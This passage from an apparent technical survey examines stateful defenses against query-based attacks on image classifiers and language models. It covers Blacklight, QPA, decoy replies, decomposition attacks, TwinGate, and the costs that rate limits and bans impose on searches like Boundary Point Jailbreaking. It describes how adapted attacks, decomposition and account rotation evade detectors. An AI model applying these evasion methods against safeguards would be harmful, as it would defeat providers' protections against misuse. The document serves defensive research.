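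Feng and colleagues also tried to repair Blacklight. With the wider threshold that raised false positives to 0.9%, every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Changing the rounding step and window length left success rates at 80% or higher. Combining Blacklight with PIHA gave rates between 63% and 95%, and a combination also has the false positives of both detectors. They considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, but argued that an attacker could detect the randomness and that a random label might happen to be the wrong label the attacker wanted.

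Their one experiment on text is a reason for caution about Blacklight's good results on movie reviews. They confirmed that Blacklight reduced an existing attack's success rate from 100% to 0%, but a preliminary adapted version of the attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted version changed about 20% of the words on average, which a reader might well notice.

### Judging a whole sequence of queries

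An adapted attack can make each query just different enough from the earlier ones to avoid detection, but it usually still sends hundreds or thousands of queries derived from the same picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), a different team from Blacklight's, designed a detector (QPA) that looks for this larger pattern and described it in *Query Provenance Analysis*.

QPA puts the queries from all accounts in a graph, where each query is a point and lines connect similar queries. When a new query arrives, QPA connects it to the most similar earlier one, unless the share of hashes they have in common is below a minimum. That share is the line's weight. The provider sets the minimum by loading 1,000 legitimate pictures and taking the 90th percentile of the similarities between them.

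Most attacks sample around a picture, move a step, and sample again, so their queries grow into a large, orderly tree. Ordinary pictures mostly stay separate or form small groups. QPA gives each connected group G an anomaly score, which is the sum of the weights of its lines:

PAS(G) = Σ weight(e), over all lines e in G

Suppose an attack sends 16 queries, and each one after the first shares 40% of its hashes with an earlier query. A detector that requires a 50% match would miss them all. Li and colleagues instead draw a line between matching queries, weight it by the share of hashes they have in common, and add up the weights. The attack's 15 lines give it a score of 6, while a customer who uploads the same photo twice creates one line and a score of 1. They use the sum because an adapted attack can make its queries less similar, which would also lower an average, but can't easily avoid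 sending many queries.

QPA then checks whether the highest score is unusual, using a standard method called Grubbs's test. It calculates

(Y_max − Ȳ) / s

where Y_max is the highest score, Ȳ the average score and *s* the standard deviation. If the result exceeds a critical value, the group counts as an outlier, and QPA repeats the test on the rest until it finds no more. The critical value corresponds to a 1% significance level, which means a 1% chance of finding an outlier where none exists.

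Some legitimate groups also get high scores, so a small neural network classifies each outlier as a likely attack or not, based on its shape. It runs only on groups of about 15 queries or more, because smaller ones have too little structure. When Li and colleagues removed this check in one set of tests, the false positive rate rose from zero to 5.29%. QPA keeps the 20 highest-scoring groups in memory, moves the others to disk, and clears everything once a day.

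They compared QPA with Blacklight and PIHA using the same six attacks as Feng and colleagues. For the original attacks, they mixed the attack queries into a stream in which 1% of queries came from an attacker.

| Average result | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack queries detected | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries until first detection | 5 | 5 | 20 |
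| Success rate of Feng and colleagues' adapted attacks | 78% | 88% | 4% |
| Video frames wrongly flagged | 32% | 24% | 0.23% |

Most of Blacklight's average false positive rate comes from one result on handwritten digits. The difference between Blacklight and QPA is more striking on video frames. Blacklight's designers had reported a false positive rate of 1.74% for video, so the rate presumably depends a lot on how similar the chosen frames are. QPA did well on these frames because they formed several scattered groups, while attack queries formed a single dense group.

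QPA's flags were correct 98% of the time, but that figure depends on the share of attack queries in the stream. If a service received 100 attack queries for every million legitimate ones, the same detection and false positive rates would produce 96 correct flags and 400 false ones, so only about 19% of flags would be correct.

The need to wait for about 15 queries also means that the defense can miss attacks that finish sooner. The adapted attacks did best on CIFAR-10, where one succeeded 20% of the time and another 18%, because they sometimes finished within ten queries. The daily reset also lets an attacker stay below the detection point by spreading the work over many days. Li and colleagues estimated that this would take 333 days, but they based the estimate on an average attack of 6,721 queries. The shortest attack in their tests averaged 167 queries, and QPA took about 45 to detect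 it, so the same calculation gives less than four days.

The 4% success rate comes from adaptations that researchers had designed against detectors that judge one query at a time. Li and colleagues argue that spacing queries widely enough to break up the graph would make the attack fail, but they didn't test an attack designed against QPA. They also trained the neural network on examples of the same six attacks they used to evaluate it, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would recognize an unfamiliar attack.

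### Adding the model's outputs over time

Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, use a different signal to separate attacks from harmless runs of similar pictures. They track how the probability a classifier assigns to each possible label changes from query to query. They expect the probability of a given label to fluctuate without a pattern across a series of security-camera stills. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the probability tends to drift as the attacker approaches a wrong label. The provider can record these probabilities even if its customers see only the label.

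The first of the detector's two phases collects similar queries. It resembles Blacklight but rounds pixel values more coarsely, in steps of 80 instead of 50, and adds some randomness. A value *x* has a small extra chance of being one step higher after rounding, equal to

(1/w) × (x mod q) / q

where *q* is the rounding step and *w* the number of values in a window. With a window of 20, a pixel value of 40 has a 2.5% chance. This makes it harder for an attacker to work out exactly how far apart queries must be. The detector then compares a random selection of windows with those from earlier queries. The first phase can afford to be sensitive, because the second is there to remove false positives.

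Once a group contains at least 15 similar queries, the second phase takes the label that the model gave the first query and lists the probability of that label for every query in order. It applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks whether values in a series depend on earlier ones. The test statistic is

Q = n(n + 2) × Σ ρ_j² / (n − j)

where *n* is the number of queries and ρ_j the correlation between each value and the one *j* places before it. The sum covers a chosen number of values of *j*. A steady drift makes nearby values resemble each other and gives a large Q, while random fluctuation gives a small one. The detector flags the group if a Q this large would occur less than 2.5% of the time in a series with no pattern.

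With that limit, the second phase should wrongly flag about 2.5% of patternless groups. Lee and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 2% when they chose it. A stricter limit of 1% produced no false positives in their sample, but it caught only 52% of attack sequences, while the chosen limit caught all of them.

Lee and colleagues tested the complete detector on five attacks, using the first 50 queries of each attack sequence. It caught all the attack queries on CIFAR-10 and at least 98% on ImageNet. It had no false positives on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet its false positive rate averaged 6% and reached 9% for one attack. Blacklight's false positive rate on the same streams averaged 31% for CIFAR-10 and 42% for ImageNet. These rates are much higher than those in the QPA tests partly because the streams were deliberately difficult, with camera stills making up 2,000 of the 7,000 legitimate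 pictures. But the stills had been shuffled, which would remove any natural drift and make the second phase's task easier.

Another test kept the stills in order. The detector correctly classified all 100 attack sequences and all 300 harmless ones from each dataset, while Blacklight wrongly flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. This is good evidence that the time pattern helps, but zero false alarms in 300 trials is still compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 1%, which would be high for a large service.

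The evidence on adaptive attackers is thinner. Lee and colleagues tried Feng and colleagues' adaptation with two attacks on 20 pictures from each dataset, and only against the first phase. No attempt succeeded within 50,000 queries. But both attacks also failed against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported success rates of 82% and 98%. Lee and colleagues' version therefore seems to have been much weaker than the original, so its failure is weaker evidence for the new detector than it first appears. They also didn't test whether an attacker could hide the drift in the probabilities. Blacklight was the only other detector in their experiments, so it is unclear whether the time pattern would improve on QPA.

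## Detecting repeated attempts in prompts to language models

Detectors for image attacks look for queries that resemble each other. This works less well for language models, because legitimate prompts resemble each other far more often than photographs do. A shop that uses a model to sort customer emails may send the same page of instructions thousands of times a day, changing only the email at the end. A detector built like Blacklight would flag nearly all of these prompts.

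Honest users also act a little like attackers when a model refuses to help them. A nurse who asks about the lethal dose of a drug and is refused will probably explain her job and ask again. An attacker who uses a method like PAIR, however, may send prompts that share a purpose but hardly any words.

A prompt's similarity to an earlier one is much stronger evidence of an attack when the model refused the earlier prompt. The model answers nearly all of the shop's near-copies, while most attempts in a jailbreak search fail. A hypothetical service receives a million legitimate prompts a day, 300,000 of them near-copies that apps build from templates. It wrongly refuses 5,000 others, and a third of those users, about 1,700, rephrase and try again. An attacker sends 1,000 prompts, of which 900 resemble an earlier refused one. About 0.3% of the provider's flags would be correct if it flagged every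 near-copy, compared with about 35% if it flagged only prompts that resemble a refused one.

Even 35% is too low to justify banning anyone. Some templates also lead to refusals. For example, a forum that uses a model to sort abusive comments will occasionally send one that the model refuses to process, and every later prompt from that template will then resemble a refused prompt.

### What an attacker gains from repeated attempts

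Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, measured how much repeated attempts help an attacker when the defending model has no memory of earlier ones. In each of their 21 scenarios, the defender has a job to do and something it must not do. In one, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. An attacker model gets up to 15 attempts and sees the defender's replies to the earlier ones. The defender receives each attempt in a new session.

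Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in a total of 945 contests. On the first attempt, attackers succeeded against Opus and GPT-5.4 in 0% of contests and against Gemini in 1%. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded against Opus in 7.9%, GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and Gemini in 16.8%, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. Jain and colleagues' abstract at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, gives a similar range of 8.3% to 19.0%.

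More attempts would help even an attacker who learned nothing from them, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios to separate the effect of learning from the effect of extra attempts. With the same limit of 15 attempts, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers who couldn't won none. The samples are small, and the true success rate without this history could be almost 10%, but the difference is too large to be chance. The replies helped the attackers much more than the extra attempts did.

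When they also gave the defender a memory of the exchange, the attacker's success rate fell from 57% to 31%. It fell to 15% when they rewrote the attacker's instructions as well, to suit a continuing conversation. The defending model could see the earlier attempts, but there was no separate detector. The scenarios involve leaked secrets and planted instructions, so the result may not apply to someone seeking a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

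An attack found this way often depends on the model it was built against. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful contests. The inputs worked again on the same model in 67% of trials, but on a different model in only 12% on average. That rate varied widely between pairs of models. Attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks found on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

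### Updating the defense after each refusal

A defense can also learn from refusals. *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* (Kaneko, Talat and Baldwin, 2025) uses a small model to rewrite every prompt before it reaches the target model. The defense updates this rewriter while the service is running, which is called *online learning*. Updating the target instead would take a lot of compute and could make it lose other abilities.

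The rewriter is trained in two stages. First, it learns to turn a jailbreak prompt back into the plain harmful request behind it, which the target model is more likely to refuse. Then it is trained with the target model and rewarded when the target answers a harmless prompt well or refuses a harmful one.

In use, the system checks each of the target's replies against a list of 208 refusal phrases. If it finds one, it treats the prompt as harmful and adjusts the rewriter to make a refusal of similar prompts more likely. The reward for this adjustment is

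R = S(y, y_refusal) − α‖θ − θ₀‖²

where S is a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the target's reply *y* matches a standard refusal. The second term penalizes the rewriter for moving its internal settings θ too far from their values θ₀ before online learning began. The system also mixes in old training examples, both harmful and harmless, to stop the rewriter from forgetting them. In the experiments, it made an update every five steps.

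A search creates a particular problem for this kind of learning. The attacker sends many similar prompts in a row, and each one pushes the rewriter in the same direction, so it may adapt too closely to that one attack. Kaneko and colleagues therefore keep a running average of past updates and split each new update *g* into a part that points the same way as the average (g∥) and a part at right angles to it (g⊥). The update they apply is

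g′ = λg∥ + g⊥

with λ set to 0.01. If the average points along the first axis and the new update is (3, 4), for example, the rewriter moves by (0.03, 4). It almost ignores what it has already learned from the earlier prompts and keeps what is new. Without this step, attacks on Llama 3 succeeded about 11 percentage points more often.

They tested the defense on GPT-4o-mini, OLMo 2 and Llama 3. The table shows results for two of these models and four attacks. Llama Guard judged whether each attack succeeded. AutoDAN generates new prompts from the best earlier ones, and LLMStinger trains its attacker model on the feedback it gets.

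| Attack | Defense | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | None | 69% | 98% |
| | Rewriter, no online learning | 43% | 61% |
| | Rewriter with online learning | 30% | 31% |
| Tree of Attacks | None | 62% | 91% |
| | Rewriter, no online learning | 41% | 45% |
| | Rewriter with online learning | 24% | 32% |
| AutoDAN | None | 67% | 91% |
| | Rewriter, no online learning | 40% | 51% |
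| | Rewriter with online learning | 23% | 33% |
| LLMStinger | None | 73% | 99% |
| | Rewriter, no online learning | 47% | 62% |
| | Rewriter with online learning | 33% | 36% |

Online learning lowered the success rate by a further 13 to 30 percentage points in every combination of attack and model. This result is more convincing because the rewriter had not trained on the attack under test. But an attacker needs only one success, and roughly a quarter to a third of attacks still succeeded.

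The defense also reduced the success of two well-known jailbreaks that don't involve repeated attempts, partly through online learning. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from training on harmful prompts in general rather than from recognizing a particular search.

The system seems to have done little damage to answers to harmless prompts. Kaneko and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to a good human-written answer. It fell from 6.8 to 5.9 on GPT-4o-mini and from 7.4 to 7.0 on Llama 3. This measure is indirect and wouldn't necessarily show whether users got more unjustified refusals. The system treats every refusal as correct, so a mistaken refusal would make the same mistake more likely next time.

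The test stream also had an unusually high share of harmful prompts, at least a third, because it combined about 2,000 harmful tasks with 4,000 harmless ones from research datasets. On a live service, where the great majority of prompts are harmless, a larger share of the refusals the defense learns from would be mistakes.

### Misleading the attacker

Another approach is to make the attacker stop too early. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes ProAct, which replaces refusals with decoys, harmless replies that look like a successful jailbreak. An automated search can use ordinary refusals to identify failed attempts and try again. Of the PAIR attacks in the paper that eventually got past an input filter, only 12% succeeded on the first attempt, but 36% had succeeded by the third and 80% by the fourth.

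Blacklight's designers rejected misleading answers, partly because one might accidentally help the attacker. ProAct reduces this risk by keeping the attacker's prompt away from the model that writes the decoy. It works in three steps:

1. A judge model checks whether the target has refused. If not, the user gets the target's reply unchanged. If it has, the judge passes on a short summary of the topic.
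2. A second model writes a decoy from this summary. The decoy might announce detailed instructions and then give a string of emoji that supposedly encodes them but really encodes nothing.
3. A third model judges whether the decoy looks like a real harmful answer. If it doesn't, the second model gets the criticism and tries again, up to a set limit.

In symbols, let S_j(r) be 1 if the attacker's judge accepts the reply *r* as a successful jailbreak, and let S_g(r) be 1 if the reply is truly harmful. ProAct tries to maximize the expected value of

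S_j(r) × (1 − S_g(r))

which is 1 only for a harmless reply that fools the judge.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models with four attacks and four collections of harmful requests. The table gives the attacks' success rates on one collection, JailbreakBench, without and with ProAct. DAGR deliberately varies its prompts, and X-Teaming conducts whole conversations.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
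|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 59% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 2% / 0% |
| Tree of Attacks | 74% / 16% | 68% / 9% | 2% / 0% |
| DAGR | 94% / 41% | 88% / 33% | 38% / 6% |
| X-Teaming | 99% / 64% | 94% / 28% | 37% / 18% |

ProAct stopped nearly all PAIR attacks but was much weaker against X-Teaming. When ProAct was combined with a filter on the model's replies, X-Teaming succeeded against GPT-4.1-mini at most 2% of the time on any of the four collections, but DAGR still succeeded 30% to 41% of the time.

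These results depend on the attacker trusting an automated judge. In most of the experiments, the attacker and ProAct used the same model as a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which makes it easier for decoys to pass as real answers. GPT-5, a stronger judge, still gave decoys an average of 4.5 out of 5 for compliance. But a person who tried to use a decoy would discover that it was worthless and could resume the search. ProAct is therefore better suited to stopping unattended software than to stopping a patient human attacker.

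Zhao and colleagues report no loss of usefulness, because GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-32B scored the same on an instruction-following test with and without ProAct. However, the test consists of ordinary tasks that a model has little reason to refuse, whereas ProAct is most likely to harm people whose legitimate questions are refused. A nurse with such a question would receive confident-looking nonsense, which is worse than a plain refusal.

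ProAct doesn't remember earlier queries. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks*, combined decoys with a memory of the exchange. Their system adds up the suspicion from each turn, giving older turns less weight:

score = σ(Σ λ^(t−k) × suspicion of turn k)

where *t* is the current turn, λ is below 1, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If λ is 0.8 and three turns in a row each have a suspicion of 1, the sum is 0.64 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.44. As the score rises, the system delays its replies more and makes them vaguer. On 5,200 attack prompts that the team assembled for the purpose, it reduced success rates by an average of 69% compared with other defenses. Deliberate attack prompts can't show how often an honest user with an awkward topic would run into the delays.

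### When every request looks harmless

A *decomposition attack* splits a harmful task into separate requests that each look harmless. The restaurant chatbot from the earlier example refuses to give the recipe for the house onion soup, but a customer might separately ask which onions the kitchen buys, how long the stock simmers, and which herbs the cook keeps by the stove. These questions share few words, and the chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse any of them.

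*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a real case of the same pattern. A man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, but he had not asked it directly how to build a bomb.

Detecting a decomposition attack is a different problem from detecting a search. In a search, the attacker repeatedly attempts one thing and gets little of value until an attempt succeeds, so a provider that notices in time can prevent the harm altogether. In a decomposition attack, every answer may be useful to the attacker. A provider that notices at the fifth request has already answered four, and has to work out what the answers enable when combined.

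To measure how much decomposition helps, Brown and colleagues needed questions that weak models can't answer and that strong models refuse to answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, to make them more harmful. They kept a new question only if several strong models agreed on the answer, Claude refused to give it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four of five runs. About 1% of the questions passed, leaving 50 on biology, along with 15 on cybersecurity. They call the method Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses.

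In the attack, Qwen2.5-7B, a weak model with few restrictions, splits the question into parts. The protected model answers the parts, and the weak model uses those answers to choose a final answer. The table shows the share of biology questions answered correctly with direct questioning, the best of four jailbreak methods, and an improved form of decomposition.

| Protected model | Direct question | Best jailbreak | Decomposition |
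|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had its clearest advantage on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. But the rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates how much GPT-5 helped. Refusals count as wrong answers, while the weak model would get some questions right by guessing. Brown and colleagues define the help an attacker gets, which they call *misuse uplift*, as

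Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the success rate of the attack and r_weak that of the weak model alone. If the new questions kept the four options of WMDP's, guessing would score 25%, and the uplift from GPT-5 would be about 25 points instead of 49. With only 50 questions, a difference of a few points between two attacks also means little. The uplift in cybersecurity was smaller, partly because the models refused fewer of those questions in the first place.

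GPT-5 answered only 48% of the partial questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. A decomposition attack can therefore produce many refusals, at least when a weak model splits the original question.

### Following one user's history

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a provider could detect these attacks. They report AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

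When it classified prompts one at a time, Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on decomposed requests. After extra training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

Brown and colleagues score every prompt when it arrives and keep the 30 most suspicious from the user's whole history. A language model reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. If the detector saw only the user's most recent prompts, an attacker could defeat it by sending enough innocent prompts in between to push the harmful ones out of view.

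If a user has sent 400 prompts and 20 of them belong to a harmful task, a window of the last 30 prompts would contain one or two of those 20 on average. A buffer of the 30 most suspicious prompts could contain all 20 if the scoring were good enough. In tests with 10 to 400 prompts per user, the buffer raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge. With the specially trained Llama Guard, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the judge's ability to reason about the prompts seems to matter.

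An AUC of 0.86 is still poor for a large service. If the scores of harmful and harmless users followed two bell curves of equal width, the detector would catch about 20% of attackers at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 6% at a rate of 0.1%. Brown and colleagues found that mixing in more innocent prompts still produced many more false alarms.

Their simulated users make it hard to estimate the rates on live traffic. Even the harmless users' prompts were fragments of WMDP questions, which deal with hazardous subjects. Most real customers never ask about these subjects and would be easier to clear. On the other hand, real attackers don't supply the provider with training examples. Like any per-account history, the buffer can also fail if an attacker splits the requests among several accounts.

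### Linking requests without knowing who sent them

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the provider cannot reliably tell who sent a request. Its detector compares each new prompt with the stored prompts of all users, as Blacklight does with images, but looks for a shared harmful purpose.

TwinGate turns each prompt into two lists of numbers, using two separate encoders. The first is an ordinary language encoder, which they leave unchanged, and it gives prompts with similar meanings similar lists. They train the second to give similar lists to fragments of the same harmful task, even if the fragments concern different subjects. For a harmful fragment *i*, the training tries to reduce

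L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) × Σ log [exp(z_i · z_p / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_j / τ)]

Here *z* is an encoder output, and the product of two outputs measures their similarity. The outer sum runs over each fragment *p* in P(i), the set of other fragments of the same task. The inner sum runs over every other prompt *j* in the training batch, and τ controls how sharply the formula separates close pairs from distant ones.

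Suppose τ is 0.5 and a fragment has a similarity of 0.8 to its one partner and 0.2 to each of two unrelated prompts. The loss is about 0.47. If training raises the first similarity to 1 and lowers the others to 0, the loss falls to about 0.24.

Harmless prompts appear only in the inner sum, so training pushes them away from harmful tasks but never pulls them toward each other. When Sun and colleagues trained a version that grouped harmless prompts too, it performed far worse. The training data also includes the complete harmful request, because a fragment is easier to connect to the whole task than to another fragment.

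When a new prompt arrives, TwinGate makes up to two comparisons:

1. If the ordinary encoder finds a stored prompt with almost the same meaning, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision on that prompt.
2. Otherwise, it uses the trained encoder to find the stored prompt with the most similar purpose, and blocks the new prompt if the similarity exceeds a threshold.

The first step is meant for templates and other repeated prompts. Sun and colleagues expect that without it, the trained encoder would match harmless copies with each other and block them. But if TwinGate wrongly blocks the first prompt from a template, it will block the copies too. The step also limits TwinGate's use against a simple search, because a close copy of a prompt that TwinGate passed would pass again, even if the language model had refused the original.

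Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 3.62 million prompts. It includes about 604,000 unrelated harmless prompts, 251,000 harmless tasks split into parts, and 8,681 harmful tasks split by three models. In a test on tasks it hadn't seen in training, TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of harmful tasks, with a false positive rate below 0.2%. An earlier monitor that reads a window of recent prompts had a false positive rate above 10%.

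They also tried requiring more than one earlier match before blocking a prompt.

| Earlier matches required | Harmful tasks interrupted | Average position of the first blocked request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

Even with the strictest setting, an attacker typically gets one or two answers before the first block, and may still complete the task after one request is blocked.

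TwinGate did better against an automated attacker that could react to blocks, reducing its success rate from 99% without a defense to 9%. Sun and colleagues explain that the database also stores the attacker's failed attempts, which makes later requests for the same task easier to recognize. Rephrasing raised the success rate to 16%, and even an attacker with a complete copy of the detector reached only 18%.

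They also offer a mathematical limit on how many fragments can escape detection:

n_max ≤ (2R / arccos τ_int)^d

R is the widest angle between the harmful task and any of its fragments, τ_int is the similarity threshold for blocking, and *d* is the number of dimensions in which the fragments can vary. The number of fragments is limited because undetected fragments must keep a minimum distance from each other, and the available space is finite. But this limit is too loose to offer much protection. If the term in brackets is 2 and *d* is 20, it allows about a million fragments. The experiments are much better evidence that TwinGate is hard to evade.

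The false positive rate is less certain. Some of the harmless prompts came from real chatbot users, but Sun and colleagues removed duplicates and anything a safety filter flagged. The test therefore contained none of the repeated templates that the first comparison is meant to handle, and few of the borderline questions most likely to cause false positives. At the reported rate, a service with a million legitimate prompts a day could wrongly block up to 2,000 of them. As with Blacklight, the rate would probably rise as the database grows.

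Speed is less of an obstacle. TwinGate handled more than 1,700 prompts a second on four GPUs, with nearly all delays below 0.3 seconds. But one GPU can hold only about six million prompts, or 100 minutes of traffic at 1,000 prompts a second. Sun and colleagues merged similar entries and kept most of the detector's accuracy with a database a quarter the size of the traffic, which would extend the period covered to nearly seven hours. A provider could buy more GPUs to catch attackers who spread their requests over several days, but it would have to keep all its customers' prompts, in encoded form, for that long.

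## What rate limits and bans add to the cost of a search

Rate limits and bans depend only on how many queries an account sends and how many are flagged, whereas the detectors in the last three sections examine what queries contain. An attacker can wait or open another account, so the value of rate limits and bans depends on how much money and time they add to a search.

### A cost model

Two formulas give a rough estimate:

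money = Q × p + (F / T) × a

time = Q / (r × n)

Q is the number of queries the search sends, and *p* is the price of one query. F is the number of those queries that are flagged, T is the number of flags an account can receive before the provider bans it, and *a* is the price of a new account. In the second formula, *r* is the rate limit per account, and *n* is the number of accounts the attacker uses at once.

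Suppose a search sends 1,000 queries at one cent each and the provider flags 200 of them. If the provider bans an account after 50 flags and a new account costs $3, the attacker pays $10 for queries and $12 for four accounts. If the provider limits each account to ten queries a minute, the search takes 100 minutes using one account at a time, or 50 minutes using two at once.

The price of an account includes the phone number or payment card needed to open it. The provider chooses T, the number of flags that leads to a ban, and an attacker whose search draws fewer than T flags loses no account. The next section covers providers' actual ban rules.

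The first formula adapts a measure from research on image classifiers. Researchers had usually compared attacks by their total number of queries, as if each query cost the attacker the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed counting flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

Here c₀ is the basic cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flagged one. If an account costs *a* and is banned after T flags, each flag costs the attacker a / T, which gives the formula above.

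A flagged query sets an attacker back more than an unflagged one because the provider may suspend the account or block the attacker's network address. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on such attacks, includes human review as another possible response and argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

Debenedetti and colleagues estimated from Facebook's published rules that a flagged query costs an attacker roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an unflagged one. Under those rules, seven violations led to a one-day restriction on posting and ten to a 30-day restriction, while a user could put 1,000 harmless photos in a single album. In one of their tests, an attack on a commercial detector of sexual images sent 225 queries and drew 172 flags. At seven flags per account, that attack would need 25 accounts.

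Under a rate limit, an attacker who sends many queries needs either many accounts or a lot of time, even if few of the queries are flagged. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) gives the example of an attack on X, formerly Twitter, that sends a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If X suspends an account after ten violations, the 100 flagged queries use up ten accounts. But X also limits each account to 2,400 posts a day. An attacker who opens a new account each time they reach that limit would need about 400 accounts for the million unflagged queries. Sending them all from one account would take more than a year.

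### Boundary Point Jailbreaking

Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in February 2026, is a fully automated search that needs an unusually large number of queries. Its only feedback is whether the classifier blocked each query. Davies and colleagues ran it against two classifiers that guard against biological misuse: Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, as they protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2025, and the classifier that checked prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5 earlier that month.

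| | Constitutional Classifiers | GPT-5's input classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 660,000 | 800,000 |
| Cost of the queries | about $330 | about $210 |
| Average score without the jailbreak | 0% | 0% |
| Average score with the jailbreak | 25.5% | 75.6% |
| Average of the best score in 50 attempts | 39.9% | 94.3% |

The score measures how fully a reply covers the technical details listed in a rubric. The jailbreaks were universal, since they worked on questions that had not been used in the search. Simple re-prompting raised the average score against Anthropic's classifiers to 68% and the best-of-50 score to 80.4%.

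These averages leave out empty replies, so they overstate how often a single attempt works. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because Davies and colleagues used different questions for each company. The search attacked only the classifiers. To get past the models' own refusals, Davies and colleagues added a jailbreak that people had found by hand, which they say is much easier to find.

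The accounts they used were exempt from bans, so the $330 and $210 cover only the first term of the formula, Q × p. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, a summary of the work for a general audience, acknowledges that repeated flags would probably get an ordinary account banned.

Estimating the second term takes three assumptions, none of which comes from a provider:

- **Half the queries draw a flag.** In the six image attacks that Debenedetti and colleagues examined, the share was between 50% and 84%.
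- **The provider bans an account after 100 flags.**
- **A new account costs $5.**

The search against Anthropic's classifiers would then draw 330,000 flags and use up 3,300 accounts, which would cost $16,500. Including the queries, the total would be $16,830, about 51 times the cost of the queries alone. The search against GPT-5's classifier would use up 4,000 accounts and cost $20,210 in total.

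If the provider also limits each account to 60 queries a minute, 660,000 queries take 11,000 minutes, or about 7.6 days, on one account at a time. The GPT-5 search would take about 9.3 days. Davies and colleagues say they tested GPT-5's classifier on November 6 and 7. If the whole search ran on those two days, it averaged at least 278 queries a minute, more than four times the assumed limit.

Finding enough accounts might be harder than paying for them. Each would last 200 queries, so the attacker would need a new one every 200 seconds for more than a week. Opening 3,300 accounts by hand, at five minutes each, would take almost seven weeks of full-time work.

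The bans also weaken the rate limit. An attacker who has to obtain 3,300 accounts anyway can use ten at a time and finish in about 18 hours without buying any more. A cap on how quickly new accounts can start sending queries would slow such a search more than a stricter limit on each account.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table changes the assumptions for the search against Anthropic's classifiers.

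| Assumptions | Accounts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Half flagged, ban after 100 flags, $5 per account | 3,300 | $16,830 |
| 10% flagged | 660 | $3,630 |
| 90% flagged | 5,940 | $30,030 |
| Ban after 1,000 flags | 330 | $1,980 |
| Ban after 10 flags | 33,000 | $165,330 |
| $0.50 per account | 3,300 | $1,980 |
| $50 per account | 3,300 | $165,330 |
| 10% flagged, ban after 1,000 flags, $0.50 per account | 66 | $363 |
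| 90% flagged, ban after 10 flags, $50 per account | 59,400 | $2,970,330 |

The total ranges from $363 to almost $3 million, so the $16,830 is only an illustration. The finding that even slow bans matter is more reliable. If half the queries are flagged and accounts cost $5 each, replacing banned accounts costs the attacker more than the queries do, as long as the provider bans each account before its 5,000th flag.

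A provider can raise the cost of a search tenfold by banning accounts after a tenth as many flags, but honest customers get flagged too. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate queries, an honest customer's account reaches ten flags after about 10,000 queries. A busy app might send that many in an afternoon, though most people chatting with a model would take years.

The share of queries flagged is a fairer test than the number of flags. Over 200 queries, the attacker in this example would get about 100 flags and the average honest customer 0.2. A provider could therefore act long before the hundredth flag, although clustered false alarms would remain a problem.

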